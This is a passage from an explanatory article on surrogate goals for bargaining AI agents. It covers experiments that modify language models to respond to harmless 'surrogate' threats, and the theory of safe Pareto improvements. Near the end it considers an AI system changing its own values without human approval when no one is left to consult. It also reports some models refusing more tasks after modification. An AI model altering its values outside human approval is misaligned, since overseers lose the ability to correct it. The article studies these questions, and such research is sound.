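A fourth method, which gave the model extra training in the rewriting step, also matched the responses much better than prompting did. In both three-step methods, the model does each step in a separate conversation. The conversation in which it decides whether to give in contains only an ordinary threat, so it can't reason that its user has nothing to lose.

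To measure the match, the researchers sampled 20 responses to the ordinary threat from the original model and 20 to the surrogate threat from the modified one. If the original model gave in 12 times and the modified one 8 times, the rates differed by 0.2, for a squared difference of 0.04. They averaged these squares over the scenarios and corrected for chance. Without the correction, a model that had exactly a 50% chance of giving in to either threat would show an average squared difference of 0.025, as if its rates differed by 16 percentage points. A corrected value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 points. The methods ranked the same for all the language models, although the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model also refused the rewriting so often that the three-step method produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

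An agent might also pursue the surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine one that wastes its owner's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. They tested for this with 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning. The last column of the table gives approximate results. The three-step method did best because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers as usual. Prompting also lowered some models' scores on tests of general ability. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores.

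Baumann suggests two ways to avoid such side effects. The surrogate goal could concern something that rarely happens by itself, like the platinum sphere, or it could stay dormant until someone makes a threat. A dormant goal requires the agent to tell threats from ordinary trade. That was easy in the experiment, where the model only had to look for someone threatening to burn their own money, but in real bargaining it is often unclear what counts as a threat.

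The results show that a model can copy a pattern of responses from one kind of threat to another, but not that the pattern was sensible to begin with. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write long instructions to make the models' ordinary behaviour varied enough to test. No threatener took part, so the experiment couldn't show whether Alice would switch from advertisements to burning money.

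The models are also old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are several generations behind the leading models of late 2026. Newer models would probably detect and rewrite the threats more reliably. The scenarios were also limited, because they allowed only two answers, giving in or refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a real target could do other things, such as answering hostile advertisements with favourable ones. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

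### Whether the threatener would switch

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent minds. If she thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, she will threaten to run the advertisements instead, and the agent will respond as it would have without the goal. Baumann therefore thinks that the target is no worse off than before if the threatener doesn't believe the goal is real.

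But Alice has reason to doubt that Bob's agent really cares about burning money, because Bob would do even better with an agent that only pretended to care and then ignored the threat. A target that has really adopted a surrogate goal may also prefer to keep it secret, because disclosing it could attract threats. Baumann suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI system from the start. A threatener might also check the goal by running an accurate simulation of the agent. Clifton mentions cryptographic proofs that could reveal an agent's surrogate goal without revealing how it would respond to a particular threat.

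Even if Alice believes Bob's agent has the surrogate goal, she has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money when both threats cost her the same and work equally well. Clifton suggests making the surrogate goal slightly cheaper to threaten. If Bob's agent treated the burning of $95 like $100 of hostile advertising, Alice would save $5 whenever it refused. Bob could instead make his agent less likely to give in to threats of advertising, but Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this would change how it responds to real threats, which could hurt him if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal.

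Alice might also threaten to both burn the money and run the advertisements, to put as much pressure on the agent as possible. Baumann suggests making the agent's concern grow with the size of the harm to the surrogate goal. If burning $200 worries the agent twice as much as burning $100, Alice can raise the pressure by threatening to burn more money, without adding the advertisements.

The right price is hard to find because threateners differ. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, counts private information among the two main obstacles, and Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows how much it would lose from each threat through damage to its reputation or the reactions of others. Suppose the advertisements would bring one threatener $50 of extra business, reducing their net cost to $50. She would rather run them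 than burn $100. Another threatener expects to lose $50 on average from a lawsuit over the advertisements, which raises their cost to $150, so she would rather burn the $100.

The switch also makes the second threatener more willing to threaten. With $200 to gain, she used to need a better than 43 per cent chance that the agent would give in, but now she needs only 33 per cent. Bob could attract the first threatener by making his agent fear the burning of slightly less than $50 as much as it fears the advertisements. But then the second threatener would find a threat worthwhile even if the agent had only about a 20 per cent chance of giving in.

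### More threats, and further surrogate goals

Baumann wants a surrogate goal to leave threats exactly as attractive as before. In the table, Bob loses $220 from an ordinary threat and $160 from a surrogate one, so he gains overall unless the number of threats rises by more than 37.5 per cent. This margin would be much wider for a target facing a catastrophe, and narrower for one whose agent nearly always gives in, since the surrogate goal saves nothing in those cases.

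Making threats less attractive carries a different risk. A threatener who loses out may punish targets for the change by attacking what they really care about. A policy of refusing all threats could provoke the same response. Baumann therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal before considering any harsher policy, so that any punishment would be aimed at the surrogate goal instead.

The costs of the two threats may also change at different rates. A platinum sphere of the size Baumann describes would weigh about 880 kg, and it could become much cheaper to make if mining improved. The sphere is also an odd choice because a threatener who made it would still own the platinum, whereas burnt money is gone. Baumann thinks a better surrogate goal would become easier or harder to threaten along with the original one.

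An agent that has come to fear burning money has a reason to protect itself from that fear by adopting a second surrogate goal, and then a third. Clifton notes that each new goal would have to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the target could give away much more than it would have with only one. If each goal took 5 per cent fewer resources to threaten than the last, a threat would take about half the resources after 14 rounds. Baumann proposes binding the agent not to change its goals again, though he admits that it isn't clear how. An agent that follows updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could adopt the policy of taking threats against the surrogate goal seriously.

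Surrogate goals may also work less well when a threat affects several people. If Alice threatens one person's life, she pressures the whole family, but if each relative has a different surrogate goal, she can pressure only one of them at a time by threatening a surrogate goal, so she may prefer the original threat. Baumann would like people who share an original goal to share a surrogate goal too, but finds it hard to see how they would agree on one, since the choice is so arbitrary.

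### Why timing matters

Suppose Bob first arranges for refusals to cost him nothing, and then decides how often his agent should refuse. He might raise the rate from 20 to 60 per cent, which would cut his average loss from $160 to $80 and Alice's average gain from $140 to $20. If the agent still gave in to the threat of advertisements 80 per cent of the time, Alice would go back to making that threat. If Bob raised the refusal rate for both threats, Alice would have no reason to welcome the surrogate goal, and Bob would be at greater risk from any threatener who ignored it.

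The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a target can reduce this temptation by adopting the surrogate goal before it makes any other decision about bargaining. The target then really does mind the burning of money when it decides how often to refuse, so it has as much reason for caution as it would have with the advertisements. The researchers haven't settled exactly what the other side would need to see. It might be enough that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its opponent accepts the arrangement. A stricter rule would also forbid an agent from demanding 60 per cent of some resource in either case if it would have asked for only 50 per cent had it known from the start that the opponent would decline.

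### What would make agents take part

A change that would benefit everyone may still fail if each agent has reason not to adopt it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that "renegotiate" after their demands clash. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems bargain over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose fighting for control without the device. The change takes effect only if their proposals match.

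DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had met all of the other side's demands. This guarantee still allows large losses, but it rules out the doomsday device. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists three of these assumptions that it wants to relax or understand better.

- Agents commit themselves independently, without seeing what the others have done. In reality, one might announce its commitment early to influence the rest. Unpublished work at the center suggests that the main argument survives without this assumption, but the researchers still need to check the details.
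- Agents don't expect opponents who stay out to bargain harder against those who take part. The argument is that an agent can offer the milder outcome only to opponents who don't bargain harder, so doing so would forfeit the offer. But an opponent might look only at whether the agent uses such arrangements at all, and raise its demands on that basis.
- Agents can check what another program would have done if they had chosen differently. Without this, Alice can't tell whether Bob's agent is refusing more often because she accepted the surrogate goal. The center asks whether full delegation to an agent with a surrogate goal could avoid the problem, since Alice would then only have to verify the agent's goals.

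The agents must also choose the same improvement. Alice would like Bob's agent to fear the burning of $80 as much as the advertisements, while Bob would prefer $99. They could fail to agree on the amount, just as they could on the market. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each agent names a set of acceptable outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that the choice tends to become harder when the players can pay each other, because they can also argue over how to share the gains.

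The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement. But it worries that people or early AI systems will first make commitments that rule out such improvements, as agents in a commitment race might. A developer could do this by accident by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The center's research agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting people is impossible, and says this would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, because the AI system would have to judge whether a change to its values was really a surrogate goal and whether anyone was left to ask.
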